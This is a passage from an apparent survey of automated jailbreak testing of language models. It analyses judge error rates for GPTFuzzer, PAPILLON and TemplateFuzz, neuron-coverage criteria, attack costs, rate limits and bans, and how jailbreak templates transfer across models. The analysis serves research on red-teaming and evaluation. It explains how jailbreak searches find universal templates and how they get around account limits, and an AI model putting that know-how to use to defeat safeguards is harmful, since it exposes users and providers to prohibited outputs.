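False positives do more harm in a fuzzer because it uses the judge's verdicts to decide which templates to keep. When GPTFuzzer tries a new template on 100 questions, it adds the template to its pool if the judge accepts even one response. Suppose the target refuses all 100 questions and the judge wrongly accepts each refusal with a probability of 2.7%. If the mistakes are independent, GPTFuzzer adds the useless template with a probability of $1-0.9729^{100}$, or 94%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the probability is still about 10%.

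The reward rule doesn't correct this. Because of its minimum credit, one mistake can earn a template as much as forty real successes.

In practice, the judge's mistakes probably aren't independent. If a template makes the target refuse in an odd style, the judge may misread dozens of those refusals as successful jailbreaks. The template then gets a high score, and the search generates new templates from it, because the score doesn't distinguish a weakness in the judge from one in the target.

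Searching for one question at a time carries a different risk, because the run stops at the first response the judge accepts, even if the judge is wrong. With 500 attempts and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the judge would record a success on 39% of questions even if the target refused every time. When GPTFuzzer started from the 47 templates that had never worked, it recorded successes on 21 of 46 questions, or 46%. A false positive rate slightly over 0.1% could produce that result without any real jailbreaks. Someone would have to read the 21 responses to rule this out.

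False positives are much less likely to explain the other runs. Starting from the best five templates, the fuzzer succeeded on all 46 questions after an average of 22 queries, far too few for such rare errors to account for the result. In the weaker run, 25 questions had no recorded success after 500 attempts each, so the false positive rate there must have been far below 2.7%.

### PAPILLON's two-level judge

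PAPILLON first uses a RoBERTa model to check whether a response looks harmful. This model doesn't check whether the response answers the question, so a harmful but irrelevant response would pass. Gong and colleagues therefore added a second judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rates each response that passes from 1 to 10 for how fully it breaks the rules and answers the question. PAPILLON accepts scores of 8 and above. Running RoBERTa first saves money because it filters out most refusals before they reach the more expensive GPT-3.5 Turbo.

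Using a second judge to check the responses that the first accepts can greatly reduce false successes. If RoBERTa and ChatGPT made mistakes independently, at the rates Yu and colleagues measured, the two together would accept 83% of real successes and 0.3% of failures. If 1% of responses were real successes, 72% of the accepted ones would be real, up from 26% with RoBERTa alone. The true gain is probably smaller, because both judges may well misclassify the same responses.

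Gong and colleagues also ran the search with only the first judge. GPT-4 assessed the final results for both versions:

| Target model | Search with the harm judge only | Search with both judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 40% | 80% |
| Gemini-Pro | 42% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 36% | 58% |

This is good evidence that a lenient judge harms the search itself. With only the harm judge, the program stops at the first harmful-looking response, even if it is off topic, and leaves its remaining attempts unused. Adding the second judge raised results on the three easier open models by 6 to 10 points. But part of the improvement may come from similarities between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They are made by the same company and may judge responses similarly, so prompts chosen to pass one are more likely to pass the other.

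To check the threshold, the researchers asked 30 volunteers whether attacks with different scores had worked. The volunteers agreed with the judge on all 166 cases that scored 8 or more. They also counted two of the three cases that scored 7 as successes, so the threshold rejects some real jailbreaks.

Perfect agreement on 166 cases suggests that few reported successes were false, but 139 of those cases had the maximum score and were presumably easy to judge. No case scored below 7, so the test can't measure how many successes the judge missed. It also gives no separate error rate for the RoBERTa stage, which matters because responses rejected at that stage never reach the second judge.

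### TemplateFuzz's learned rules

Shen and colleagues wanted a judge as fast as a phrase list and nearly as accurate as a model. They used active learning, in which a program picks out the examples that would be most useful for a person to label:

1. Run a phrase list and a model-based judge on the same responses.
2. Have people read the responses on which the two disagree.
3. Where the phrase list was wrong, add a pattern that would have caught the mistake.
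4. Repeat until the two agree on more than 90% of responses.

The original list contained only signs of refusal, and the new one also has signs of compliance. The procedure reduces how many responses people have to read, but it can't find mistakes that both judges make, because nobody reads a response on which they agree. Signs of compliance are also risky in this search because one of TemplateFuzz's mutation rules changes the text just before the model's response, which can lead the model to start agreeably even if it never answers.

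For validation, two of the researchers labelled 520 responses from TemplateFuzz's own attacks, each produced with a different chat format. That is closer to the judge's real job than GPTFuzzer's test was. The two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.89. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

| Judge | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
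| Original phrase list | 83.5% | 78.1% | 11.2% | Under 1 second |
| Model-based judge | 89.4% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 24 minutes |
| Improved phrase list | 88.3% | 92.7% | 8.0% | Under 1 second |

The last two rows can't be right. A judge that accepts 97.5% of successes and rejects 97.5% of failures must be 97.5% accurate, not 89.4%. By the same reasoning, the improved list should be about 92% accurate. The first row is consistent and implies that half of the responses were real jailbreaks. If the improved list's accuracy and true positive rate are correct, its false positive rate must be about 16%, which would make it worse than the original list at rejecting failures.

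The judge seems reliable on plain refusals, since it recorded very few successes on most models when Shen and colleagues asked the questions directly. It is more likely to misjudge the unusual responses that altered formats produce, which are the ones the search selects.

### Checking the judges independently

Two projects from 2024 focus on judging jailbreaks in general, independent of any one attack. JailbreakEval is a toolkit that collects different kinds of judges, so a tester can run several on the same responses and see where they disagree. StrongREJECT is a set of prohibited questions with its own scoring method. It scores a response on whether it refuses and how specific and convincing it is, instead of giving a yes or no. A vague response such as "The murderer is someone the family trusted" would score low even though it doesn't refuse.

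In the October 2026 study by Moshood and colleagues, people confirmed only 19 (6%) of the 312 apparent failures that automatic judges had found. The researchers, at Oregon State University, wanted to test the safety claims that developers make in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's behaviour and test results. They made 1,836 altered versions of 97 prohibited requests without using templates, through small changes such as a synonym, an extra adjective or a paraphrase.

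A case counted as a failure if the model refused the original request but complied with an altered version that kept the harmful intent. Three classifiers voted on whether each response complied, and three researchers then read every case the classifiers flagged.

In 159 of the 312 reported jailbreaks, the alteration had removed the question's harmful intention. The model may have been right to answer those, so it would be wrong to call 94% of the reported jailbreaks false. GPTFuzzer largely avoids this problem because it never rewrites the question, whereas JADE, LingFuzz and Semantic Mirror Jailbreak do. It is fairer to judge the classifiers on the 88 flagged cases that clearly kept the intention. All 19 confirmed failures were among these 88, a rate of 22%.

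The researchers also checked 150 altered requests, chosen without regard to the models' responses, and found that 89% had kept the harmful intention, compared with only 28% of the flagged cases. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request will mostly answer the ones that are no longer harmful, so the flagged cases tend to be faulty alterations. Checking only the general sample would have led a tester to greatly overestimate how many flagged cases were still harmful requests.

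The results also varied by subject:

| Subject | Flagged | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful and violent content | 43 | 13 | 30% |
| Mental health and self-harm | 60 | 1 | 2% |
| Fairness and bias | 209 | 5 | 2% |

Two-thirds of the flagged cases concerned fairness and bias, which lowers the overall figure. For the other two subjects, the researchers used a classifier to remove altered requests that no longer seemed harmful. They didn't use it for fairness because it had mistaken some harmful requests for harmless ones. The missing filter may explain part of the difference, but the figure for mental-health requests, which were filtered, was no higher. The figure for violent and otherwise harmful content is probably the most relevant to jailbreak research, because those requests are closest to the usual test questions.

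Repeating the test doesn't expose this kind of error. Moshood and colleagues sent each flagged request to the model four more times, and about 80% of the new responses again counted as compliant. A tester could easily mistake this for confirmation, but people had rejected most of the original cases.

The human verdicts are uncertain too. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the flagged cases (kappa = 0.557), and some cases remained unclear or had no majority. They also read only what the classifiers had flagged, so nobody knows how many real failures the classifiers labelled as refusals.

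## Measuring how much has been tested

A judge decides whether a response is a failure, but its verdicts don't show how much of the model's behaviour the tester has explored. Software testers measure this with coverage, the share of a system that a set of tests has exercised.

### What template fuzzing loses

AFL also uses coverage to guide its search. Suppose a program accepts a file only if the first four bytes are right, and checks them one at a time. A blind fuzzer has to guess all four at once, from about 4.3 billion possibilities. AFL keeps the first file that passes the first check, even though nothing has crashed, and then searches for the second byte. Trying every value of each byte in turn takes at most 1,024 attempts.

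GPTFuzzer keeps only templates that succeed, so it can't build on a change that is needed for success but doesn't succeed alone. In Ding and colleagues' attack on Llama-2-7B, for example, rewording a question and nesting it in a task almost never worked separately but worked much more often together. A fuzzer searching for one question at a time would almost always discard whichever change it tried first before it found the other.

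GPTFuzzer discards fewer templates when it tries each one on many questions, since a template stays in the pool if it works on even one easy question. But if the target refuses everything, the program keeps rewriting its original seeds. It also cannot report which kinds of behaviour it never reached.

### Counting neurons

Neural networks have no useful list of branches, so researchers count neurons instead. A neuron here is one of the values a network computes on the way to its output, and its activation is that value for a particular input. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $X$ the set of test inputs, $\phi_n(x)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $h$ the threshold, then

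$$\text{NC} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \phi_n(x) > h \text{ for some } x \in X\}|}{|N|}$$

K-multisection neuron coverage is finer. The tester finds each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, divides that range into $k$ equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. If $c_n$ is the number reached for neuron $n$, then

$$\text{KMNC} = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} c_n}{k\,|N|}$$

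Here is a layer of four neurons with three inputs. The threshold is 0.5, and each neuron's range of 0 to 1 is divided into four sections.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | NC so far | KMNC so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 25% | 4/16 = 25% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% | 5/16 = 31% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50% | 9/16 = 56% |

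Input C adds nothing to neuron coverage (NC), because the only neuron it pushes above 0.5 had already exceeded that threshold on A or B. But it puts all four neurons in sections that A and B never reached, so a fuzzer guided by KMNC would keep it, while one guided by NC would drop it.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. The same three inputs give 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.25 and 25% at 0.75. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CodeAttack, found a similar drop in a real model. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, they ran 5,000 ordinary texts through Llama 2 and measured 97% coverage at 0.25 and 37% at 0.75. A neuron that stays below 0.75 doesn't clearly show that something is untested, as an unreached branch in a program does.

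### Telling jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones

The evidence that activations distinguish jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones is much stronger than the evidence that coverage helps find new jailbreaks. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

Work on measuring how much of a language model has been tested comes mainly from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. The seven researchers worked at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and three of them had also worked on MasterKey. They tested five coverage criteria on OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. They left out k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) because finding each neuron's range would mean running all the training data through the model. Storing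 the internal states for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes.

The researchers measured how much coverage grew when they added 500 prompts of another kind to 1,500 ordinary requests. The figures are averages over the four models for the attention layers, which combine information from different words. The column for plain prohibited questions is calculated from the results for each model.

| Criterion | What it measures | Paraphrases of ordinary requests | Plain prohibited questions | Jailbreak prompts |
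| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | Neurons above a threshold | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that rank among the ten most active in their layer | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Distinct combinations of the most active neurons | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | Clusters of similar activations | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| Neural coverage | How activations vary together | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

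Jailbreak prompts raised neuron coverage almost five times as much as paraphrases did. The pattern count didn't distinguish the two, because nearly every added prompt produced a new pattern, so adding 500 prompts of either kind to the original 1,500 raised the count by about 33%. The 44% increase in neural coverage came largely from OPT-125M, and the increase on Llama 2 was only 5%. Zhou and colleagues judged neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage the most dependable.

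It is less clear what these increases mean. OPT-125M and Pythia-12B have no safety training, so a jailbreak has no trained refusals to overcome. Yet jailbreak prompts raised neuron coverage by 24% on Pythia, more than on any other model. The criteria also separated the prompts best at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Both results suggest that coverage responds to unusual text rather than to a failed refusal. Zhou and colleagues accept that unusual templates may explain the result on the models without safety training. Their comparison did not include harmless questions in the same templates, which would have tested this.

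They also used the activations to build a jailbreak detector. A small neural network takes the number of active neurons in each block of the model's attention layers and labels the prompt as ordinary or a jailbreak. After training on 2,500 prompts of each kind, it averaged 93.61% accuracy over three models and six test sets. It detected between 93.5% and 99% of MasterKey's prompts, which the researchers had set aside for validation. On Pythia, though, it wrongly labelled 18% of the ordinary questions in one set as jailbreaks.

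The detector did best on OPT-125M, at 95%, so it evidently detects a type of prompt rather than whether a model's safety training is about to fail. That could still help a defender. But the result doesn't show that raising the coverage total helps a fuzzer find new jailbreaks, because a classifier can tell two groups of prompts apart either way.

### Does raising coverage find more failures?

Zhou and colleagues tested this directly, but only on a small scale. They ran two searches from five jailbreak prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with GPT-4 writing ten new versions of each prompt in each of five rounds. One search carried forward the versions that raised coverage most, and the other chose versions at random. The guided search produced 32 successes out of 250 prompts, and the random search produced 12 out of 250.

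The guided search was already ahead by 6 to 2 after the first round. If both searches began with the same five prompts, as the description implies, coverage had not yet influenced the results, and chance alone had produced this threefold lead, which was proportionally slightly larger than the final one. The test also didn't include GPTFuzzer's rule of keeping whatever succeeds, which coverage guidance would need to beat.

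Ren and colleagues ran a much larger test, though not on jailbreaks. They worked mainly at Chinese institutions, including the University of Science and Technology of China. Their models date from 2018 to 2023 and range from 12 million to 7 billion parameters. In the classification tasks, an error was a wrong label after a small change to the text, such as assigning a news story to the wrong topic. They asked four questions about seven criteria:

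| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Do inputs that cause errors raise coverage more than harmless changes do? | By only 0.32% on average |
| Is coverage higher for a more varied set of inputs? | Yes, in 26 of 33 classification tests |
| Is it higher when the inputs come from more categories? | Yes, in 30 of 33 tests |
| Does it help a fuzzer find errors? | 20.45% of inputs caused errors, compared with 15.89% for random mutation |

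Neuron boundary coverage, one of the criteria, counts neurons pushed outside their normal range. On decoder models, the family that includes modern chatbots, it rose by 0.216 after harmless changes to the input and by 0.221 after changes that caused errors. Almost all of the increase came from the inputs being new. Coverage therefore seems a reasonable measure of variety but a poor sign that a test has found a fault.

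The fuzzing test followed AFL's rule of putting an altered text back in the queue if it caused no error but raised coverage. Out of 10,000 generated texts, random mutation produced 1,589 errors and guidance by neuron coverage produced 1,604, a difference well within chance. Neuron boundary coverage produced 1,815, a related criterion that counts only neurons above their normal range produced 1,801, and all three criteria together produced 2,045. Zhou and colleagues had ruled out the two more useful criteria for large models because, like KMNC, they require each neuron's range on the training data.

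Even the combined gain, 29% more errors than random mutation, may overstate the benefit of guidance. The random baseline altered only the original texts, while the guided fuzzer could alter the same text repeatedly, and a text with several changes is more likely to get a wrong label. A baseline that kept randomly chosen altered texts for further changes would have been a fairer comparison. Guidance also took about four minutes for the classification tasks and over two hours for translation and summarisation.

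*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) did include a version that kept inputs at random. Jiayang Song and Lei Ma worked on it and later, with Ren, on the more sceptical study. *LeCov* has nine criteria, based on attention, neurons and the model's uncertainty about its next word. It reports that testing guided by these criteria found more failures than several existing techniques, but the failures were false or toxic statements by Llama 2 and Vicuna, not answers to prohibited questions. Coverage figures also vary widely between criteria. The same 1,000 test cases covered 99.6% of Llama-2-7B by one neuron criterion and 9.4% by one attention criterion.

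*NeuronFuzz* uses activations as a safety score for ranking prompts. This can preserve prompts that almost succeed, but unlike coverage, it doesn't measure how much remains untested.

### Coverage without the weights

Customers of a commercial chatbot can't read its activations. They can still keep track of what they have asked, and there are several ways to do so:

| Coverage of | What a full score would establish | What it would leave untested |
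| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm categories | The tester asked about every listed kind of harm | Other wordings, and harms missing from the list |
| Attack strategies | The tester tried every listed technique | New techniques and most combinations |
| Meaning | The prompts reached every region of a chosen map of meanings | Differences between prompts in the same region |
| A written specification | Every testable claim had at least one relevant test | Other tests of the same claims, and behaviour that nobody made a claim about |

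Covering every harm category is easy. SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 prohibited requests, has 44 categories, so 44 plain questions would cover them all. Moshood and colleagues used 97 of its requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of them. All the confirmed failures came from altered versions of the requests.

Strategy coverage is harder because techniques can be combined. Twelve techniques make 66 pairs, and testing each pair on 44 categories of harm would take 2,904 tests, even with one question per category. Testing techniques one at a time is a poor substitute because StructuralSleight's success on Claude 2 depended heavily on which two disguises it combined.

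To measure coverage of meaning, a program can convert each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts are close together, and count the regions that contain at least one prompt. The tester chooses the size of the regions, which affects the score much as the threshold affects neuron coverage. With large regions, testers would miss real failures, because a refused request and an altered version that succeeds can easily fall in the same region. Sixteen of the 19 confirmed failures came from a final alteration of a type that Moshood and colleagues required to have a similarity of at least 0.85 to the original request, out of a maximum of 1.

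Specification coverage starts from what a developer has said its model does. Moshood and colleagues found 56 safety claims in selected parts of the system cards for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A tester could check only 29 of these by sending prompts, because most of the others concerned the model's internal workings or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. Of the 29, only 17 had a relevant question among the 97 requests. A question counted as relevant only if the response would be evidence for or against the particular claim.

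Checking for refusal was the right test for 11 of the claims. Nine of these had a relevant question, and the researchers found counterexamples to six of them. They recorded the other three as "no counterexample observed", not as verified, and kept them separate from the two claims without a relevant question. Software testers make a similar distinction between code that ran without crashing and code that never ran.

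The mapping still depends on judgement, and the three researchers agreed only moderately on when refusal was the right check (kappa = 0.457). Specification coverage also can't replace AFL's feedback, because it identifies claims that need tests but doesn't show whether a refused prompt came close to working. And because the developer writes the specification, it could raise its score by publishing fewer claims. All 25 claims the researchers found for GPT-5.5 concerned violent or otherwise harmful content, so covering them all would not test how the model responds to someone at risk of self-harm.

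## What an attack costs

Papers usually measure the cost of an attack by the number of calls it makes to the target model. This count leaves out much of what a tester pays for, so an attack that makes few calls to the target can still be expensive.

### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to the target | Every prompt sent to the model under test | 50,000 in GPTFuzzer's multi-question run |
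| Tokens | The length of prompts and responses, which commercial services charge for | 534 per GPTFuzzer prompt in one test, and 68 per PAIR prompt |
| Helper and judge calls | Models that write, check or score prompts | At least one attacker call and one judge call per PAIR attempt |
| Local computing | Hardware for any model the tester runs | A server with eight A100 GPUs for GPTFuzzer |
| Human work | Writing seeds and labelling responses | 7,700 responses labelled by hand for GPTFuzzer's judge |

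A tester can often use less of one resource by using more of another. For example, the off-topic prompts that TAP discards use attacker and evaluator calls but don't appear in its query count. PAPILLON's users can replace GPT-3.5 Turbo with Vicuna-7B running on their own hardware. When Gong and colleagues did this, the average number of queries per successful attack on GPT-4 rose only from 27 to 31.

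The number of helper calls also depends on how many questions GPTFuzzer tries with each template. When it works on one question at a time, it needs a new rewrite for every call to the target. When it tries each template on 100 questions, it needs only 500 rewrites for 50,000 calls.

Yu and colleagues used more than 300 million ChatGPT tokens to develop and test GPTFuzzer, which would cost about $600 at the price Gong and colleagues quote, $0.002 per 1,000 tokens. Labelling 7,700 responses would take 64 hours, assuming 30 seconds each (my estimate), so the labelling would have cost more than the ChatGPT tokens at any wage above about $9 an hour.

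### Query counts and what they include

| Attack | Target model and its year | Calls to the target | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTFuzzer | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 2023 | 22 to 359 | Average per resistant question, depending on the seeds |
| GPTFuzzer | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 2023 | 50,000 | One search for templates that work on many questions |
| GPTFuzzer | ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, 2023 | 80,000 | One search for templates that work on all three models |
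| GCG | Open models, 2023 | 500 steps × candidates per step | One suffix |
| PAIR | GPT-4, 2023 | 24 | Average over successes only |
| TAP | GPT-4, 2023 | 28.8 | Average that seems to include failures |
| TAP | GPT-4o, 2024 | 16.2 | Average that seems to include failures |
| TurboFuzzLLM | GPT-4o, 2024 | 20.3 | All calls divided by the number of successes |
| GPTFuzzer, rerun by Goel and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | 73.3 | All calls divided by the number of successes |

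GCG mostly uses local computing, since it runs on the tester's own copy of a model. If each step tests 500 candidates, for example, a run of 500 steps evaluates 250,000 suffixes. Yu and colleagues ran it four times for their comparison, which would bring the total to a million. Each evaluation takes less computing than an ordinary query because the model only scores a fixed opening instead of writing a response. Gong and colleagues list GCG at exactly 100 queries on every open model, the same as their limit, so they probably counted each step as one query.

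Averages that leave out failures can make a bad attack look cheap. By Gong and colleagues' figures, TAP is the cheapest attack on GPT-4, at six queries per success. But it succeeded on only 2% of the questions, which would be one question out of 50. The last column below is my estimate of the full cost, assuming 50 questions and 100 calls for every failure:

| Attack on GPT-4 | Success rate | Queries per success, failures left out | Queries per success, failures included |
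| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAPILLON | 80% | 27.2 | 52 |
| GPTFuzzer | 22% | 19.6 | 374 |
| PAIR | 12% | 16.7 | 750 |
| TAP | 2% | 6.0 | 4,906 |

The ranking reverses completely. GPTFuzzer's highest average, 359 calls, may understate how many calls each success took, for the same reason. It comes from the run that started with failed templates and succeeded on 21 of 46 questions. If the average covers all 46, the run took about 16,500 calls, or 786 per success.

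The hardest questions take more queries than the average, even when the average includes failed attempts. On a 2023 version of GPT-4, TurboFuzzLLM used 4,000 queries to succeed on 160 of 200 questions, an average of 25 per success. Goel and colleagues report that it needed about 8,000 to succeed on all 200, so the last 40 took roughly 100 each.

### PAPILLON's price comparison

Gong and colleagues support their case for short prompts by comparing what GPTFuzzer and PAIR cost to reach 30% success on ten questions with GPT-4. The third and fifth rows are calculated from their figures:

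| | GPTFuzzer | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average queries | 44.6 | 84.5 |
| Average tokens per prompt | 534 | 68.3 |
| Prompt tokens for ten questions | 238,164 | 57,714 |
| Reported cost | $22.55 | $11.78 |
| Implied price per 1,000 prompt tokens | $0.095 | $0.204 |

Both attacks sent their prompts to GPT-4, so the implied prices should be the same, but PAIR's is more than twice GPTFuzzer's. (I have read the query figures as averages per question. If they are totals for all ten, both prices are ten times higher and the mismatch remains.)

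The dollar figures must therefore include something besides the prompts. GPTFuzzer's total bill implies a price of at most $0.095 per 1,000 prompt tokens. At that price, PAIR's prompts would cost $5.46, leaving at least $6.32 of its bill unexplained.

GPT-4's responses are the most likely missing cost, because commercial services charge for output as well as input. The attacker and judge models also use tokens, and PAIR's attacker repeatedly processes a growing record of the exchange. But at the quoted ChatGPT price, $6.32 buys about 3.2 million tokens, or 3,700 per PAIR query, which seems too many for a cheap helper model to account for the whole gap.

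Shorter prompts save money, but much less than their length suggests. PAIR's prompts were about an eighth as long as GPTFuzzer's, but each query cost more than a quarter as much. If every query carried the same extra cost, the two bills would work out to $0.079 per 1,000 prompt tokens plus just under one cent per query. The extra cost would then make up 17% of GPTFuzzer's bill and 61% of PAIR's.

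### When a template search pays for itself

PAIR and TAP start a new search for every question. A template search costs more at first, but the tester can then reuse the results for a few queries per question. If the search costs $F$, each reuse costs $u$ and the per-question attack costs $v$, the two methods break even at

$$n = \frac{F}{v-u}$$

questions, as long as $v$ is larger than $u$.

In published tests on GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM used up to 4,000 queries to search for jailbreak templates. Goel and colleagues then tried the templates on 100 new questions. The best template worked on 69% of them, and the best five together worked on 92%. A tester who starts with the best template needs one query for 69% of questions and at most five for the rest, an average of no more than 2.24. As a rough comparison, TAP averaged 16.2 queries on GPT-4o, with a similar success rate of 94% on its own questions.

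| Unit | Template search | Each reuse | TAP, per question | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to the target | 4,000 | 2.24 | 16.2 | 287 questions |
| Prompt tokens | 2.1 million | 1,196 | 1,106 | Never |
| Dollars | $202 | $0.113 | $0.226 | About 1,800 questions |

The last two rows use GPTFuzzer's prompt length and cost per query for TurboFuzzLLM, and PAIR's for TAP. They are only illustrative, but they show how much the comparison depends on the unit of measurement. Long templates offset the savings from making fewer calls, and reusing them takes slightly more prompt tokens than a new TAP search.

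The comparison also counts every call in the search as overhead, although TurboFuzzLLM got answers to 196 of 200 questions during the search. TAP would have needed about 3,240 calls for those 200 questions. If the tester wanted them answered anyway, the search takes only 760 more calls than TAP, and TurboFuzzLLM makes up that difference after another 54 questions.

TAP needs helper calls for every question and a finished template needs none, which strengthens the case for templates. But developers can train a model to refuse a template, and if they do this before the break-even point, the search has lost money. The two tools' figures also come from different question sets and judges, so they are not a sound basis for choosing between the tools when the costs are close.

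### Effort against current systems

The query counts above are for models from 2024 or earlier. Recent reports on better-protected systems measure the hours of expert work, GPU time or dollars needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a broad set of requests.

The time testers at Britain's AI Security Institute took to find a jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly 40-fold, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* summarised these results, from two years of testing, in December 2025. A 40-fold increase would turn ten minutes into nearly seven hours, which is still within a specialist's working day.

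Developers use far more computing than that in their own searches. OpenAI reports in *GPT-5.6*, the safety documentation for a 2026 model, that it used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The eight-GPU server used for GPTFuzzer would need ten years to do that much computing. An attacker can stop after finding one weakness, whereas a developer tries to find them all, so this figure does not estimate what an attacker would need.

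FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, put a dollar price on searching for attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July 2026 with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of serious harm.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
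| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak among attacks of this kind, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. Random search also found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model that is cheap to jailbreak overall can still be well protected in one area.

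The prices depend on how they are calculated. The $58 is FAR.AI's total spending on Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the figure for cyberattacks alone at $24. The technical report separately estimates that an attacker would spend $206 to find one universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok. That estimate assumes the attacker drops weak candidates after a quick test, and testing every candidate in full would raise it to $954. Timm and colleagues found that the choice of method didn't change the ranking of the models.

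The automatic judge's errors probably make the two weaker models look more expensive to break than they are. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the judge had missed 24% of the real successes. An attack that works on 90% of requests would then score about 69%, below the 75% threshold.

The prices also exclude the experts' time and the cost of building the toolkit, even though 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so the $14,200 limit doesn't apply to GPTFuzzer, PAIR or TAP, which all adapt in this way.

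### Rate limits and bans

These prices don't include any losses from getting caught. Yu and colleagues list the large number of queries GPTFuzzer needs as a limitation, and warn that a service may block a tester who sends them too quickly. Repeated failures can also get accounts suspended, as on Baidu's Ernie.

Rate limits slow an attack even when nobody loses an account. At an assumed ten calls a minute, a 50,000-query search takes three and a half days, while a PAPILLON attack of average length on GPT-4 takes under three minutes. Yu and colleagues also hit the limits often when they used GPT-4 as a judge, which was one of their reasons for training a small model to run locally.

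Bans most hinder attackers who are still searching for a working template, because most of their prompts fail. If a service suspends an account after 20 refused requests, an attacker who needs 27 attempts per question will often lose an account before succeeding, while one whose template works on the first or second try may never reach the limit. A provider can therefore slow the search for templates without changing the model.

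Open models have no query limits, because the tester runs them privately. Yu and colleagues suggest that when a commercial service allows few queries, a tester could find templates on another model, then try them on the service. This saves money only if the templates still work there.

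## Whether attacks transfer to other models

An attack transfers if it works on a question or model that played no part in finding it. There are four kinds of transfer. Suppose someone finds a template by asking the bookshop's chatbot "Who is the murderer?":

| What changes | What transfer would look like |
| --- | --- |
| The question | The template also works with "Does the detective survive?" |
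| The model | It works on a rival shop's chatbot, which runs on another company's model |
| The version | It still works after the developer retrains the first chatbot |
| The safeguards | It still works after the shop adds a filter that checks every response |

Success at one of these doesn't establish the others. For example, TurboFuzzLLM's best five templates for GPT-4o worked on 92% of new questions, but that test didn't measure how they would do on another model. A filter can also greatly reduce how many answers reach the customer without making the model itself less vulnerable. If a template gets answers to 90% of questions and the filter blocks 95% of those answers, the customer sees answers to only 4.5% of the questions.

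### GPTFuzzer's transfer test

Yu and colleagues tested whether templates transfer to new questions and new models at once. They ran GPTFuzzer on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together, with 100 questions and a limit of 80,000 queries. Testing each new template on every question and model took 300 queries, so the limit allowed 266 templates. A template joined the pool only if it succeeded "in at least one question across all three models", which probably means at least one question on each model.

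They then took the five templates with the highest success rates and tried them on 100 new questions, using the three source models and nine others. These are the top-5 results they report in figures:

| Model | Used in the search | Top-5 ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, Vicuna-7B | Yes | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B, Baichuan-13B | No | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | No | 95% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | No | Over 90% |
| Claude 2 | No | 90% |
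| Llama-2-70B | No | About 80% |
| Bard | No | 61% |
| GPT-4 | No | Over 60% |

The paper's introduction gives the rates for Bard, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 without mentioning that they allow five attempts per question. It also gives 95% for PaLM 2, while the results section gives over 96%. The first row is evidence only of transfer to new questions, and Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-70B are larger relatives of source models, so the other six rows are the best evidence of transfer between unrelated models.

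Yu and colleagues had no API access to Claude 2, PaLM 2 or Bard, so they tested them through the public websites. Those sites may have added their own instructions or filters, and the results don't show how much of the resistance came from these additions rather than from the models.

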